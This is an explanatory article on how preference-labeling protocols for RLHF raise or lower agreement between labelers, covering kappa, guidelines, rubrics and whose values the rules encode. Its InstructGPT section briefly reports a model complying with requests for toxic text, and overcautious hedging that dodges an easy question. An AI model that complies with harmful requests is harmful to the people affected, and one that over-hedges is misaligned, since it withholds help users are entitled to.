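# How Annotation Protocols Raise or Lower Agreement Between Preference Labelers

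## What labelers do and how their agreement is measured

Developers pay or recruit preference labelers to read two responses that a language model wrote to the same prompt and mark the better one. They need these judgments because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. In the usual procedure, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers fit a scoring model to human feedback, then train the system to behave in ways that score well. Lambert adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that asking people to compare answers is practical because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

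In recent datasets, two labelers choosing between the same two responses disagree on roughly 20% to 30% of pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from the responses and the people, and some comes from the protocol, which is everything the designer fixes about the labeling: who labels, with what instructions, on which pairs, on what scale and in how much time. Changing the protocol can raise agreement by making labelers more accurate, but it can also do so by making their judgments more alike without making them more accurate. For example, if the designer told everyone to pick the longer response, agreement would be near-perfect, but the labels would lack validity because they would measure length instead of the quality the designer wanted to measure.

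### From a prompt to a reward model

Lambert prints two short poems about a goldfish. Suppose both respond to a prompt asking for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g. Poem A follows this rule from its opening words, "Golden swimmer", but poem B breaks it by opening with "In circles bright". A labeler makes one comparison by reading the prompt and both poems side by side, consulting the guidelines (the written instructions on what counts as better) and clicking on one poem.

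Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while a scale with an even number of steps, such as the eight-point one in Anthropic's early work, has no tie. The choice of scale affects measured agreement, but developers often discard the degree of preference afterward. Lambert notes that the Anthropic team, like others, kept only which response was chosen for training. The label is also purely relative, so the chosen response may be the better of two bad ones.

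Projects often collect several labels per pair and combine them, because any one labeler can make a mistake. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three of 16 experts judge each pair of research reports and took a majority vote. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels per pair and averaged the three that were closest together.

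The labels then go into a reward model, a model that predicts which response people would prefer. It assigns a score R to each response y, given the prompt q. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out the standard equation that links scores to comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(q, A) − R(q, B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly.

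Disagreement between labelers reduces the lead that training gives the preferred response. Suppose four labelers judge the goldfish poems and three pick A. For that pair taken alone, the best-fitting lead is ln 3, or about 1.1, because the equation then gives A a 75% chance of being picked. If all four had picked A, training would keep widening the lead. A developer who takes a majority vote before training loses this difference, since a 3–1 split and a 4–0 split become the same label. The data also don't show whether a dissenter read carelessly or simply liked poem B.

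### Agreement rates and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people give the same label. With three or more labelers per item, researchers usually average over all pairs of labelers. Labeler-labeler agreement compares people doing the same job. Labeler-researcher agreement compares a labeler with the people who designed the task, so it measures how well labelers have learned what the designers want. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of social skill in role-played dialogue, reports a similar measure. Three experts set reference labels for 152 items, and individual labelers matched those labels 83.6% of the time. Neither labeler-researcher agreement nor agreement with experts shows whether the designers or experts want the right thing.

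Some agreement is luck. Two people who flip coins between A and B will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeler uses each label. It equals the product of the two labelers' shares for each label, summed over all labels. If both labelers choose A and B equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. An agreement rate of 73% then gives κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. If the labelers instead have four equally likely options and agree on 60% of items, chance agreement is 0.25 and κ = (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. The raw rates differ by 13 points but the corrected figures are almost the same, so raw rates from different task formats cannot be compared directly.

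Real datasets show the same effect, but kappa also depends on how often labelers use each option. The experts in Lv and colleagues chose between two reports and agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which by the calculation above gives a kappa of 0.43. The labelers in *Social Arena* had four options (A, B, both good, both poor). All three labelers agreed on 39.2% of items, exactly two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on the rest. When exactly two agree, one of the three possible pairings matches, so the pairwise rate is 39.2 + 52.5 / 3, or about 57%. If labelers had used the four options equally, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa would be 0.42, close to that of the report experts. But about 39% of votes went to A and 44% to B, which left 17% for the two kinds of tie. With those shares, chance agreement is at least 36% and kappa drops to about 0.32. The benchmark's own comparison with random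 guessing assumes four equally likely labels, so it overstates how far agreement is above chance.

When labelers give nearly every item the same label, kappa can be low even if they almost always agree. In a check of 200 items for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use a remembered preference, one labeler accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was exactly 0. Two people who accept nearly everything have given no evidence that they would spot the same bad item. The label shares were less uneven in *MKA* (2026), where human experts and an automated grader passed 69.1% and 69.9% of criteria. Chance agreement there was 0.691 × 0.699 + 0.309 × 0.301 = 0.576, so their 96.2% agreement gave a kappa of 0.91. In an ordinary choice between A and B, shuffling the order of the responses keeps the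 shares near half and mostly avoids the problem.

Three relatives of Cohen's kappa turn up often:

- Weighted kappa, for graded scales, treats near misses more leniently than wide ones. In the quadratic version a disagreement of two steps costs four times as much as a disagreement of one.
- Fleiss' kappa handles more than two labelers per item and works out chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together.
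- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it allows for missing labels and for different kinds of scale.

### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

The simplest model of labeling error assumes that every pair has a better response and that each labeler independently picks it with probability p. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

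agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Under the formula, 73% agreement implies that each labeler picks the better response about 84% of the time (p ≈ 0.84). Labelers who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, and labelers who are right 70% of the time agree on only 58%. So labelers can be fairly accurate even when their agreement rate is modest. But labelers who pick the worse response 84% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

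In the simple model, a system can match labelers more often than they match each other, so their agreement rate is not the ceiling it is often taken to be. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and judge their own system's 65.7% accuracy against it. But 71.4% agreement implies p of about 0.83, so a system that always picked the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92% of the time. Even if neither report is better and one is only more popular, a system that always predicted the popular choice would match a random labeler at least as often as two random labelers match each other. The agreement rate is therefore a floor for such a predictor, and Lv and colleagues' system has more room to improve than they suggest.

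The model is too simple, though. It assumes that labelers make independent errors, but they share biases. If two labelers believe the same confident falsehood, they agree and are both wrong, yet the formula counts their agreement as accuracy. The model also assumes that one response is better. Without the rule about the letter g, two readers may prefer different goldfish poems without either being mistaken, in which case p doesn't measure anything.

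Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose 46% of pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and labelers choose at random on the other 54%. Agreement is 0.46 + 0.27 = 73%, as before, but the average labeler is right only 73% of the time. The formula would have given 84%. A fuller model lets p depend on the gap in quality between the two responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some direct evidence of uneven difficulty. Its participants compared answers to their own past queries, and ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later. They picked the same side in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better, though both groups are small.

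### Agreement rates in 2025 and 2026

Two other sources report agreement as a simple percentage. In *GDPval* (2025), an evaluation of AI on professional work, experts ranked unlabeled deliverables from their own occupation, spending over an hour on each comparison on average, and agreed 71% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human labelers agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled items.

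| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Choice between two research reports, three experts | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| *GDPval* | Expert ranking of two or more work deliverables | 71% |
| *TaP* | Preference labels on 300 sampled items | Nearly 80% |
| *Social Arena* | A, B, both good or both poor, three labelers | About 57%, from the shares above |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Five-point scale, same person after three days | 68.0% on the same side |
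| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Six-step scale without a tie | Quadratic-weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering |

Where people report an overall preference, raw agreement between two of them ranges from the high fifties with four labels to nearly 80%. The kappa of 0.890 stands out partly because its quadratic weighting penalizes small differences of degree only lightly, and partly because Wang and colleagues filtered the data before measuring agreement. They dropped outlying labels and then discarded any pair on which the three remaining labels still lay more than two points apart. They credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high figure. For the dataset's predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the same two steps brought kappa to 0.843, and removing pairs with an average preference of zero raised it to 0.878. Because a kappa computed this way covers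 only the labels left after filtering, it should not be read as the chance that two new labelers will agree.

People can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow enough. In *MKA*, experts gave pass or fail verdicts on single criteria, mostly factual, quantitative or structural ones, and matched each other 99.8% of the time. Labelers who give an overall preference have to decide for themselves which criteria count and how much, and most of the disagreement seems to come from those decisions.

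### Three causes of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on labeler disagreement, sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the labelers. Grouping them into mistakes, unclear instructions and different values is more useful for designing a protocol. The goldfish poems can produce all three. One labeler may overlook the rule about the letter g and pick poem B by mistake. Another may notice the rule but have to guess whether following it matters more than better verse, because the guidelines don't cover this. A third may understand the instructions fully and care more about the verse.

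Labelers often make mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which labelers gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In the repeat test in the table, people judging answers to their own queries failed to pick the same side in 32% of cases, even with the same instructions and presumably the same values. Disagreement on 30% of pairs is therefore not strong evidence that two labelers have different values.

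The survey reports that labelers' moral values influence their judgments of offensiveness more strongly than where they come from, and that their political and racial attitudes correlate with their judgments of toxicity. On less charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are, demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreements. Lv and colleagues found that agreement also varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.503 for reports on law and regulation and 0.348 for reports on the arts. Differences in taste are the obvious explanation, though "better" may also be harder to define for an essay on painting.

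A protocol choice that reduces one cause of disagreement may not affect another. Training and more time can reduce mistakes, but they will not reconcile two people who want different things from a poem. Recruitment changes which values are represented among the labelers. Guidelines clarify instructions, but they can also hide differences in values, because a labeler who follows a written rule records the answer it requires instead of their own.

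## How detailed guidelines change agreement

Instructions to labelers can be as short as "choose the better response", or they can define and rank every criterion and include worked examples. In a controlled experiment on hate speech, detailed guidelines reduced disagreement between labelers by about three quarters. There is less evidence on preference labels, and the results are more mixed.

### What guidelines can settle

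A prompt might ask why the Moon has phases. Response A takes four paragraphs to explain that we see a changing share of the Moon's sunlit half, name the phases in order and explain why there isn't an eclipse every month. But it gives the length of the cycle as 27 days instead of about 29.5. Response B explains only why the phases occur, in two correct sentences.

Suppose response A is more complete than response B but contains a wrong number. If the guidelines only ask for the better response, each labeler has to decide whether the extra material outweighs the error. If six of ten labelers pick A and four pick B, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of labelers agree, or 47%. Now suppose the guidelines say that correctness comes first and completeness counts only when both responses are equally correct. Anyone who notices the error has to pick B. If nine labelers notice it and one doesn't, 36 of the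 45 pairs agree, or 80%. The remaining disagreement comes from a missed error, whereas before it came mostly from labelers weighing correctness and completeness differently.

A rule that put completeness first could raise agreement just as much, with nine labelers picking A. The reward model would then learn the opposite preference from the same pair. Agreement doesn't show which rule is better, or whose standard the rule should express.

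Some projects use a rule like the first. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), labelers put correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied. They also had a reference answer, which makes an error like the 27 days easier to catch. But a strict order lets a trivial slip outweigh any amount of useful material. A designer could count only errors that would mislead the reader, but labelers would then disagree about whether 27 days is misleading.

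Priority rules also depend on how the guidelines define each criterion. Under Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from a company that supplies labelers, people rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. But accuracy there includes giving all relevant information, so B is arguably inaccurate because it leaves things out, as A is because of its wrong number. Helpfulness comes first and probably favors A, but a labeler could reasonably think that a wrong answer doesn't help.

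The same ambiguity turned up in *Autorubric* (2026), where a second round of labeling checked 50 items against their original labels. Kappa for factual accuracy was 0.62, and the splits typically involved an omission that only one of the two labels treated as a factual gap. One more sentence in the definition could have settled those cases. (The original labels date from when the items were synthetically written, so the figure isn't a measure of agreement between two people.)

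Guidelines can also cover awkward cases. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, had special rules for garbled text, logical inconsistencies and misinformation. Other projects let labelers skip awkward items. Wang and colleagues had labelers flag prompts that no response could satisfy, such as a request to print a file from the computer that runs the model. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge responses, labelers rejected items that needed specialized knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking, and any item they didn't feel confident about. Rules like these can raise measured agreement by removing the pairs on which people would have guessed. The remaining labels may well be better, but the agreement rate then describes an easier set of pairs than the original set.

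Worked examples help when a definition is hard to put into words. The labelers who scored student essays for *ICLE++* (2026) could award half points, which caused many of their disagreements. They thought that describing each half-point score and providing more labeled examples during training would probably improve their agreement.

Finally, the guidelines can tell labelers when to call a tie. Labelers for the *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, were told to use ties "sparingly, only if you really can't decide". Those in *Selective Context Preference Optimization* could choose a tie whenever two responses were equally good. When two responses are so close in quality that the choice is almost arbitrary, two labelers who see them the same way might each guess and pick different responses under the Aya instruction, whereas both would record a tie under the other.

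### An experiment with three sets of instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that designers should choose between prescriptive labeling, in which people apply one written standard, and descriptive labeling, in which they give their own view. Under a prescriptive protocol, disagreement signals that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, so the designer has a problem to fix. Under a descriptive protocol, disagreement may be the information the designer wanted, and agreement measures how divided people are instead of how well they worked.

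The instruction "Choose the better response" gives labelers no standard, but it doesn't clearly ask for their personal taste either. One labeler may pick the response they like, while another guesses what a typical user or the designer would like.

To see how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful, and only the instructions differed between groups.

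| Group | Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Ignore what others might think. | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Ignore personal feelings. Link to detailed guidelines. | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same question as the prescriptive group, with a one-sentence definition. | 72.5% | 0.15 |

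Detailed guidelines cut the disagreement rate from 26.1% to 6.3%, a statistically significant difference. The control group, which received only a short definition, agreed about as little as the group that gave personal opinions, and the posts that divided each group didn't differ systematically. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views.

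The wording of the definition may explain this. It counted a post as hate speech if the post was abusive and targeted either a protected group or people for belonging to one, but it didn't say what "abusive" means. Two labelers who disagree about whether an insulting joke is abusive can both apply the definition faithfully and reach different answers. The choice of posts made disagreement more likely, because a short definition had already failed to settle them. Röttger and colleagues took all 200 from an older dataset in which labelers had worked with a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph, and they chose only posts on which those labelers had split two to one.

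The control group's printed instructions omit the request to set personal feelings aside, so that request may account for some of the gap between the control and prescriptive groups. The effect is probably small, because telling annotators to be objective doesn't help them decide what is abusive.

A kappa of 0.20 may look surprisingly low for people who agree on nearly three quarters of items. The reason is that chance agreement was high. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives:

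chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.739 − 0.20) / 0.80 ≈ 0.67

With two labels, chance agreement of 67% means that the group used one of them about 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The labelers did only about 6.5 points better than chance, out of a possible 33. If they had used both labels equally often, 73.9% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48. The prescriptive group's chance agreement implies a split of roughly 83 to 17. Since its labels were slightly more lopsided, its much higher kappa reflects a real drop in disagreement rather than a more even split.

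The size of the effect may not carry over to preference labels. The labelers answered one yes-or-no question about posts of at most 140 characters, while a preference labeler weighs several qualities across two responses that may each be a page long. The posts were also unusually divisive, which left a lot of room for agreement to rise. Röttger and colleagues measured only agreement, so the experiment doesn't directly show how often the prescriptive group applied the guidelines correctly.

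### Itemized criteria against overall judgments

A rubric goes further than other detailed guidelines by having labelers score a response on separate criteria, often with a yes or no for each. The designer then adds up the scores using fixed weights. In principle this should raise agreement, because labelers no longer decide for themselves how much each criterion counts.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared rubrics with overall preferences. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Then 51 practicing lawyers judged the responses. Each lawyer alternated between tasks where they scored three responses against a rubric written by legal experts and tasks where they compared three responses in pairs.

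Overall preferences tracked the intended quality better than rubric scores did. Lawyers chose the response from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead in only 54.2%, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. Using the rubric also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation against 1.9. One problem was that most criteria didn't separate the responses. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on a single criterion across two quality levels, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. This would happen if, for example, a strong memo and a mediocre one both earned the point for identifying the right clause, even though only one analyzed it well.

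But much of the advantage of overall preferences may come from length. The response intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker response to be longer than the excellent one and had lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent response won 70.3% of these before the change and 43.7% after. If being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, and the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered, then length had raised the original win rate by half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points. With responses of equal length, the win rate would be about 57%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. However, the two figures cover different sets of pairs, and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Longer legal answers can also contain more useful analysis, so lawyers who prefer them aren't necessarily biased.

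The study doesn't show which method produces more agreement. A lawyer's preference matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, though they were mostly reading different responses from the same quality levels. For rubric scores, the reliability coefficient was 0.442, based on 206 cases in which more than one lawyer scored the same response. These numbers can't be compared because the first is a raw rate of matching the majority and the second is a coefficient on another scale. Lawyers also scored responses one at a time under the rubric but saw them side by side in the comparisons, so the criteria weren't the only difference between the methods. A closer test of detailed guidelines would have labelers read the criteria and then compare the responses, which Yang and colleagues suggest as future work.

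Other studies show that agreement depends heavily on the kind of criterion. The experts in *MKA* agreed almost perfectly on items that were mostly factual, quantitative or structural. For *VABench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial skills, three labelers answered nine yes-or-no questions about each recorded attempt by an AI system. They were unanimous on 95.7% of items, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.94.

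People agree much less on criteria that call for more interpretation. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people scored students' written answers, and their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics. They agreed more on the overall score, possibly because two readers may credit the same strength under different criteria, which creates disagreement on both but leaves their overall impressions similar.

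Splitting a judgment into parts also gives labelers more chances to disagree. If two labelers match on each of four criteria 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they match on all four only 66% of the time. Labelers in *PairPref* agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a remembered preference applied to a situation, but when they had to select every acceptable reply, they chose exactly the same set in only 62% of situations. Reporting agreement on single criteria can therefore make a protocol look more reliable than it is for the final label.

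Earlier work had shown that a detailed rubric doesn't guarantee agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 labelers trained for 30 minutes, then scored Korean responses from 1 to 5 using a rubric, specific criteria and a reference answer. Two labelers gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and their scores differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time.

Results for models that grade responses are mixed too. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), adding examples and context to a rubric brought a model's scores closer to human scores, but the gain depended on the subject and the model. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve a model's evaluations, and that unhelpful checklist items often overlapped with items people had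 written. Neither result is about agreement between human labelers, but the second is a reason to test even sensible-looking criteria before relying on them.

### Making labelers cite the rule

A label doesn't show which rule the labeler applied, if any. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had some labelers record the rule instead of the label. The task was to classify sentences from news articles as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines, five for subjective sentences and seven for objective ones. Two labelers assigned labels as usual. Two others saw a version of the guidelines that didn't mention the categories, and picked the guidelines that fitted each sentence. The researchers then converted those picks into labels. Both teams worked on the same 200 sentences, in two batches of 100.

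Citing guidelines didn't raise agreement on the labels. Krippendorff's alpha for the citing team was 0.46 in the first batch and 0.58 in the second, compared with 0.54 and 0.62 for the team using the usual method. With only two people on each team, individual differences could easily explain that gap. The difference in time was clearer, with the citing team taking about 150 minutes per batch and the other team about 60.

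The benefit of citing guidelines was that it showed the reasons behind the labels. The two citing labelers chose exactly the same guidelines for only 85 of the 200 sentences. For 66 of the other 115, their different choices still led to the same label, so by this count they agreed on the label for 151 sentences. Alpha for the guidelines themselves was 0.29 and 0.39.

Agreement is fragile when labelers choose the same answer for different reasons. Two labelers might both pick the short answer about the Moon, one because the long answer contains an error and the other because they dislike long answers. This raises the agreement rate, but they will disagree on the next pair, where the short answer contains the error. A designer who knew their reasons could have predicted this and clarified the rule about length.

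Several preference projects collect looser evidence of reasons. *Cheems* labelers highlight the faulty passages in a response. *PRIMEAPE* labelers write two or three sentences on each of five criteria, and Wang and colleagues asked for 10 to 50 words to justify each preference. But people can choose first and find a reason afterward. Ruggeri and colleagues raise this objection to recording a label and a guideline together, so they hid the categories from the citing team. Hiding the categories would be much harder in a comparison, because any labeler can see that a criticism of response A counts in favor of response B.

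### Gaps, conflicts and unread pages

No set of guidelines covers every case. Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, so labelers will sometimes have to use their own judgment. These gaps don't always lower agreement. When guidelines are incomplete, experts draw on unwritten criteria. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) notes that crowd workers who have only the written text don't know these criteria and may therefore make similar mistakes. They would then agree with each other but be wrong by the experts' standard. A designer who looks only at agreement between labelers would miss these mistakes, but checking labeler-researcher agreement could reveal them.

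Other disagreements cannot be resolved by adding a rule. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trains a set of reward models on a large collection of preferences, found that some preferences remain "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even under a structured protocol. *Cheems* in effect accepts this. Its labelers score each response against set criteria, but when two responses get the same score, they compare them on overall preference with no detailed criteria. That may be the most honest way to treat close pairs, but it leaves labelers without detailed guidance where they are most likely to disagree.

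Longer guidelines reduce some disagreement, but only if labelers read them. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of content guidelines. Labelers who have to consult a document need enough time for each item and an interface that makes the relevant rule easy to find. In Ruggeri and colleagues' study, which had only 12 guidelines, labelers using the standard method still said they relied more on their own criteria over time and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

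This may be harmless if labelers have already learned the rules, which is one purpose of practice rounds and discussion. But they can only look up a rule if they realize they need it. Someone who misses the wrong number in the long answer about the Moon will think A is clearly better and have no reason to open the guidelines.

Adding rules also makes it more likely that two of them will conflict. If one rule rewards completeness and another penalizes unnecessary length, two careful labelers can follow the guidelines and still disagree about the Moon answers. A priority order solves this only if it is strict, so that the higher criterion always wins. Mercor ranks its three criteria but also asks labelers to explain any trade-offs between them, and a strict ranking would leave nothing to trade off. A labeler could reasonably read the ranking as strict or flexible, and the written explanation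 would record the conflict without resolving it.

### Examples that labelers copy

Worked examples can make an abstract rule concrete, but people also pick up unintended patterns from them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for which crowd workers wrote questions or other test items after reading instructions with examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant word pattern, and the same patterns appeared in 60.5% of what the workers wrote. In one set of questions about the duration of events, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions.

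When Parmar and colleagues collected new items for two of the datasets with no examples in the instructions, the dominant pattern became much less common. This suggests that workers didn't use "how long" only because it is the obvious way to ask about duration. Including more examples didn't reliably prevent the bias either. In five datasets, all with relatively many examples in their instructions, the pattern was even more frequent in the workers' writing than in the instructions. The bias also affected evaluation. Smaller models trained on the full data scored about 7% higher on test items that followed the pattern than on those that didn't.

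These workers were writing new items, not judging responses, so the percentages aren't direct evidence about preference labels. But a labeler could copy a pattern of choices in a similar way. If the longer response wins in every worked example, labelers may learn to favor length, even if the guidelines never mention it. They would then agree more often for a reason unrelated to quality. The amount of detail may have a similar effect. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that defining one label in more detail can make it seem more important than the others. By the same logic, a page on factual errors and a single line on tone could lead labelers to treat tone as unimportant, even if the designer didn't intend that.

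Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a varied pool of examples. In preference labeling, this could lower agreement because labelers would no longer share the same accidental cues. A designer who wants everyone to see the same examples could instead balance them, so that the longer response wins in some and loses in others. Giving a few labelers the guidelines without examples would also be a useful check. If they choose the longer response much less often than the other labelers do on the same pairs, the examples are probably leading labelers to favor longer responses.

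## Whose preferences detailed guidelines encode

Labelers sometimes disagree because they want different things from a response. A written rule can make their labels agree, but only if some of them record a preference they don't hold. Whoever writes the rule decides which labelers must do this, and the agreement rate doesn't show whose preferences the rule overrode.

Suppose a user asks for a one-star review of a restaurant they have never visited. Response A is a convincing review that complains about cold soup and a rude waiter. Response B declines because a made-up review could hurt the owner, and offers to help with an honest one after a visit. Ten labelers read both responses carefully. Five pick A because it does what the user asked, and five pick B because they don't want an assistant to help people lie. That means 20 of the 45 pairs of labelers agree, or 44%. To get them to agree,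 whoever writes the guidelines has to decide whether doing the task or honesty takes priority.

### Rules that don't take sides

Many rules favor nobody's values. A reminder to read both responses to the end helps a labeler who stopped after the first line judge better by their own standard. Missing context can matter just as much. If the designer adds that the user wants the review for a scene in a novel, several labelers who picked B might switch to A without changing their values.

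A designer can often tell whether a rule corrects mistakes or overrides preferences by explaining it to the labelers it overrules and asking whether they now think they chose wrongly. Labelers who missed a line or misread the prompt will usually say yes, but someone who objects to fake reviews will say no and follow the rule only because the job requires it.

The test is less clear when the ambiguous word is itself about values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained on human comparisons. The researchers first had labelers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrates a protected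 class or contains violent content. The narrower questions leave labelers less to guess about, but in choosing which harms to list, the researchers also judged which harms matter.

### InstructGPT's two priority orders

The 2022 InstructGPT paper is still one of the clearest public records of how designers' preferences enter the labels. Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to those of OpenAI. They wrote the instructions for their team of about 40 contractors, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and selected labelers partly for agreeing with them. They also name other influences, including the labelers' own preferences and the prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. Many of those customers had come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

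When labelers compared responses for the training data, the researchers had them prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers had labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

Ouyang and colleagues had a practical reason for training on labels that put helpfulness first, even though they cared less about that order. Putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they hadn't settled which ones. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocuous requests too. That is a reasonable excuse for an early system, but the reward model still learned from those labels.

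The restaurant pair shows how much the order matters. Suppose nine of the ten labelers apply whichever order the designer gives them and one makes a mistake. The last column gives the lead in reward score that best fits their labels, which for a 9–1 split is ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Guidelines | Pick A (writes the review) | Pick B (declines) | Agreement | Lead in reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
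| No priority order | 5 | 5 | 44% | None |
| Helpfulness first | 9 | 1 | 80% | A by 2.2 |
| Truthfulness and harmlessness first | 1 | 9 | 80% | B by 2.2 |

As with the Moon answers, opposite rules raise agreement equally. Labeler-researcher agreement would also be the same under either rule, at 90%, because the researchers would presumably follow their own rule. These numbers are invented. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect labels.

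The actual evaluation guidelines were less strict than the table assumes. Labelers could still prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. Response A is much more helpful, and a restaurant review is hardly high stakes, so the choice depends on whether a fake review is only "slightly" less truthful and harmless. A labeler who doesn't much mind fake reviews can honestly say that it is. If three labelers take that view and seven don't, agreement falls to 24 of 45 labeler pairs, or 53%. The exception makes the rule more sensible, but it also lets labelers' own values influence their choices again.

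For borderline cases, the guidelines had labelers ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is close to asking for a personal preference, though the rest of the document sets a common standard.

Some of InstructGPT's behavior seems to result from the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced much more of it than GPT-3. You would expect this from labels that put helpfulness first, but nobody can say how much that priority contributed without a second model trained on labels with the opposite priority.

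The model also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility (honesty about what one doesn't know). If so, a rule that sounds uncontroversial helped teach the model to dodge an easy question.

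Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, so the preferences weren't peculiar to a few individuals. The labelers might have made the same choices without being told, but working from the same instructions and asking questions in the same chat room should also make people's choices similar. The experiment doesn't show whether the shared preferences came from the labelers or from the researchers.

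### Three roles for labelers

Whether overruling five labelers is a problem depends on why the designer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, labelers stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every pair, so they should choose what the designers would choose. If the designers would pick A, the five people who picked B made an error, and the designers can overrule them without losing anything. Agreement between labelers and agreement with answers the designers wrote are both sensible checks here.

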